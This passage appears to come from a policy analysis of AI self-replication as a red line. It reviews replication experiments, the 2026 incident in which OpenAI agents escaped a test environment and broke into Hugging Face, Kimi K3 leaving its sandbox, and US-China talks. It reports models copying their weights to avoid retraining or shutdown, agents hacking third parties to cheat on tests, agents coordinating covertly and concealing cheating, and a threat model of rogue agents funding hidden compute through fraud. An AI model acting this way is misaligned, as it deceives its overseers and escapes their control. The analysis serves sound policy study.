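In most of these experiments, the researchers ordered the copying, so evidence of whether an AI would try it without being told to has to come from elsewhere. According to Palisade's paper, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen agents try without an order, though usually after setting up a situation that invited it. In one of the Fudan scenarios, an agent working on an unrelated task found a plan to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere. Palisade's paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, the model tried to copy out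 its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports tests of more than 20 agents in conditions closer to ordinary work, with realistic operational pressures. Over half of the models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs at once. The study separates how often an agent makes unwanted copies from how good it is at making them, and finds that the success rate is a poor guide to the risk. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat Palisade's 81% as a measure of danger. But an agent that starts too many copies because it is short of capacity is behaving more like a careless system administrator than like something trying to escape.

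An AI may not need a wish to survive in order to replicate. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests another motive, which is that developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps with nearly any problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. The report was a pilot assessment of whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start rogue deployments, meaning that they run without the company's knowledge or control. An agent inside one of these companies could skip most of the steps in the replication experiments, because the company already has the weights and chips and pays to run them.

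### The case that shutdown would fail

The scientists in Beijing and the ministers in Seoul took up replication in the spring of 2024, before any of these results. In most of the tests that companies and METR had published by then, models could complete some of the steps needed to replicate but not the whole process. If the signatories acted because of danger, they must have been relying on an argument about future models, because there was little evidence that models at the time could replicate themselves.

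There is a serious argument for forbidding self-replication long before anyone can show that it is likely. Developers can correct most problems with a model even if they discover them late, as long as they can still retrain it or switch it off. Independent copies on other people's machines would take away that control. Palisade's researchers stress that somebody would have to disable every copy, since any remaining copy could start replicating again. Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices, which have no central switch and whose owners may never look at them. On this view, the danger of replication goes beyond its immediate effects, because developers would lose the means of correcting every other mistake.

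METR set out the argument most fully in November 2024, in an analysis of what it called rogue replication. It imagined agents that earn money, buy computing power and avoid shutdown with no human in charge, and found no decisive barrier to stop them. By its estimate, agents that captured 5% of the market in one common kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend the money on chips and spread the chips over many small, hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to find. The income is the weak part of the argument, because agents that good at fraud would have to compete with human criminals using the same models and get past banks that had started to expect them.

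The other strong argument on this side is how quickly the models are improving. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test went from 6% to 81% in three releases over nine months, and open-weight models are following. Obstacles such as the shortage of suitable servers matter less each time a smaller model learns to do the same work. In an unofficial variant of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, rogue AIs begin to spread in mid-2026 and cause so many crises that the great powers start to cooperate. By early December nothing on that scale had happened, although some agents had done things on real networks that their developers never intended.

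### The comparison with ordinary malware

Security experts have dealt with self-copying software for decades, and many of them are less alarmed. In 2003 a 376-byte worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments is some 300 million times Slammer's size, and each copy needs a powerful server to run on. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on household devices to take days to double in number. Attaching a language model would hinder someone who only wanted to spread software as far and as fast as possible.

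An AI worm's one real advantage over an ordinary worm would be its flexibility. An ordinary worm relies on flaws that its author knew about, so it becomes much less effective once people fix them. An AI agent might look for another flaw, or work out how to use a device its makers had never seen. The danger of replication depends largely on whether this flexibility makes up for the worm's size, slowness and noise. At present it probably doesn't, since the agents succeeded against easy flaws on undefended machines. That could change within a few releases, and AISI's doubts about real-world success date from 2025, before the strongest results.

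The difficulty of removing every copy is also weaker evidence of danger than it first appears. The Conficker worm spread to millions of computers from 2008, and security firms were still finding it on hundreds of thousands a decade later. Nobody ever fully eradicated it, but it mattered less and less because the surviving copies couldn't do much. By analogy, a few copies of an outdated AI model on neglected machines would be a nuisance. An irreversible loss of control would require copies that stay capable relative to the systems defending against them, which probably means copies that keep improving or can steal newer models.

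In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the experts who commented on Palisade's results were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about AI running wild. A criminal with a capable agent can rob a thousand companies from one rented server without the agent copying itself. Palisade's researchers put deliberate release by humans first, since it doesn't require the model to have a motive or to escape from a company's data centre. Every model that completed their test with its own weights is free to download.

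Someone with these worries can still think replication is dangerous, because an agent that a criminal releases is just as hard to recall as one that escapes. But the worries make the red line a less complete answer, because the ministers' wording rules out copying without human approval, which hardly applies when a criminal approves every copy.

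## How governments reacted to the incidents of 2026

In the experiments on self-replication, researchers told the AI to copy itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents left their test environments without anyone telling them to. Governments and critics could have applied the red line on self-replication to these incidents, but they hardly mentioned it. They talked mostly about hacking, loss of control and late disclosure, and nobody has reported that an agent copied itself in either of the two best-known incidents.

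### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs the leading website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the system was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

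The agents were cheating, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to survive. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the answer alone would not earn them the points.

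OpenAI describes no case of a model copying itself. Hugging Face's first statement, quoted in Scientific American, mentioned "self-migrating" software, but this referred to the tools that directed the attack. The models themselves presumably kept running on OpenAI's computers.

Outside confirmation is incomplete. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, after that period. An agent trying to copy its weights elsewhere might well start with that kind of access.

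These agents had little need to copy themselves anyway, because OpenAI was already running many of them on separate tasks. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages, shared discoveries and divided up the work. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some agents read the messages, decided that the plan was unethical and refused to join in. Much of the fear of self-replication is about large numbers of cooperating agents that ignore their instructions. But OpenAI had started these agents itself, so a ban on unapproved copying would not have applied.

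### What critics and legislators asked for

Some critics said that OpenAI had crossed one of its own red lines. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several who thought the models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which the company had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" they had. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, but he pointed out that the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these models had done so.

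The critics could use this threshold, despite its vague wording, because it roughly matched what had happened and specified what OpenAI should do next. The Seoul and Beijing texts on replication cover something that apparently hadn't happened, and they don't specify what a company must do if it happens.

The Beijing statement's separate red line on serious autonomous cyberattacks is much closer to the July incident, but none of the experts Nolan quotes cited it. They may have thought the harm wasn't serious enough, since the agents obtained only limited private data. Or they may not have been thinking of the Beijing statement, in which case the absence of copying only partly explains why nobody brought up replication.

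Governments had few rules of their own to apply. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on advanced AI would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government agency, about the incident. Covino and colleagues think state laws in California, Illinois and New York probably wouldn't have required it either, because the incident seems to fall below their reporting thresholds. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement itself.

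Representative Greg Casar, who later co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, called for mandatory safety testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that a model it was investigating had also tried to hack its testing systems. It also reported that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat, and that the models rarely admitted it. The institute used these findings to argue for independent monitoring.

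On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, and that it names the July incident as an example. The switch would not work on copies running on other people's machines. The bill therefore relies on developers keeping control of their systems, which a ban on self-replication is meant to protect, although the sponsors' example was a break-in.

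Covino and colleagues drew up eleven questions for Congress to ask about the incident and the wider industry. One lists ways a model might exceed its authority, such as escaping a test environment, obtaining credentials, disabling monitoring or changing its own permissions, but it doesn't include self-replication. Because they work on AI policy and presumably know the idea well, this omission is more telling than a legislator's would be.

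### Kimi K3 and Anthropic's models

In August, the American firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had also left a test environment. Frontier Security ran the test, using software from the British institute. Some reports, such as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, described the environment as one developed by the institute, so readers could easily think the model had escaped from a government laboratory. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the network settings had left a way out, which Kimi K3 used to download the test's published files. It then searched them for solutions. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that, unlike OpenAI's agents, it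 didn't hack anyone else.

None of these reports describes Kimi K3 copying itself. A copy would have added little to the danger, because Moonshot had already made the model free to download. Before that release, British and American government testers assessed the model together, concentrating on hacking. They found it well behind the best recent models in that area, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British institute tests for replication skills in other work, but hacking was the priority for a model that anyone would soon be able to copy.

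Engadget also mentions that Anthropic's models had hacked a third-party website or service, which is again a break-in rather than self-copying. In September, the Chinese state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including one of Anthropic's, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

Warnings from Anthropic's researchers that powerful models could escape human control also drew attention in China. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of the recent warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. A ban on self-replication wouldn't have to slow AI development, so it should have been easier to raise than most limits.

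Nobody seems to have invoked the red line on replication over any of these incidents. That could mean that the line meant little and officials forgot about it after endorsing it, or that nobody had crossed it. It would be easier to tell which if investigators had made a point of ruling out self-copying, as we might expect if they considered it the worst possible outcome. OpenAI did quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible and tighten its control over access to weights in general. Those measures guard against theft as well as self-copying, but they suggest that a company can take the danger seriously without mentioning the red line.

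### From Beijing to Washington

The incidents came while the United States and China were setting up talks on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. The two governments had already held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had met 14 times since 2019.

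One of the essayists, Sun Chenghao, recommends that the two countries seek cooperation first in less sensitive areas, because they won't soon be open with each other about nuclear weapons. He lists losing control of advanced AI systems among the risks they share. By this reasoning, self-replication should have been a good subject to start with, because it is a risk to both countries and neither is known to have a military programme that depends on it. But Sun uses the phrase "red line" for nuclear weapons, and another contributor, Xiao Qian, says cyberattacks and biological risks deserve particular attention.

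The proposals experts published in September, shortly before the two presidents met again, were also about weapons and attacks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two sets, both from participants in the Tsinghua–Brookings talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or that attacks the systems controlling them. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

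Replication isn't part of the proposals as AsiaOne reports them, even though Jiang works at the same university as the researchers who announced in 2024 that AI had crossed the self-replication red line. He and Sisson worried instead that one government might mistake the other's accident for an attack and have only minutes to decide how to respond. An agent that copies itself could cause that confusion, but so could agents that never copied themselves, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

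One of Jiang's suggestions would still help limit self-replication. He wanted the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The word "approval" in the texts on self-replication is also open to different interpretations. Neither government has publicly endorsed his proposals or Sisson's.

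### What the presidents agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported after the talks on a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

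Xinhua doesn't mention replication or any other behaviour that AI systems must avoid. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, in Hürriyet Daily News, doesn't mention replication either in its account of the White House's announcement. China hadn't signed the Seoul statement, so even one sentence on self-replication would have been a notable step for the two countries.

The leaders were willing to endorse prohibitions. In the same White House statement, they agreed that Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon and that nobody should charge tolls on international waterways. They also seem to have had little to announce. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) calls the visit more pomp than substance and lists coal purchases and two pandas for an American zoo among its results.

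This omission fits poorly with the no-sacrifice explanation. If a ban on self-replicating AI required nothing of either country, it would have been an ideal announcement for such a summit. Perhaps nobody suggested it, or perhaps Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI and opposes international control of it, would have found even a symbolic limit embarrassing. The omission fits at least as poorly with the danger explanation, because the presidents met only two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. If fear of uncontrolled AI produced the agreement on this limit, the summit was a good time to repeat it.

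The incident channel could still be useful if an AI system did copy itself across borders, but a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI's security team noticed the agents eight days after they had got into Hugging Face, and according to Toner in Fortune, no policy required the company to tell the US government. Unless American companies have to report such incidents to the government, China may learn of the next one from a blog post instead of through the channel.

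### A missed opportunity or a first step

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, agrees with those who called the summit a missed opportunity. By several accounts, he writes, the channel is so far just an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. Yang also thinks both governments are wrong to copy the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which suited nuclear weapons because a few states keep them in known places under a clear chain of command. AI models spread through companies and users all over the world, so he would prefer an early-warning system like those for disease.

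His comparison fits self-replication especially well. In Palisade's experiment, an agent and its copies spread through four countries in under three hours. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the crisis over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, thinks they won't talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Thorbecke objects that a channel for reporting incidents is "inherently retroactive", and would rather have companies and researchers exchange information directly. A late warning is better than none for most incidents, but it is much less useful if the copies have already spread to machines that nobody can find.

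The more hopeful view is that governments have to get used to talking before they can agree on anything demanding. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, acknowledge that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Experts consulted by Lim and Kok also saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust between the two countries. A channel for reporting AI incidents could prepare the way for firmer limits. Officials would have to define an incident to decide what to report, and they could include any model found running on a machine whose owner hadn't agreed to it. That would give them a shared definition of self-replication, and eventually some shared evidence of how often it happens, without requiring either side to accept inspections.

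The critics describe more accurately what the presidents agreed in September. The hopeful view is a prediction about later rounds, starting with the one planned for November. As far as is publicly known, neither government has put self-replication on the agenda.
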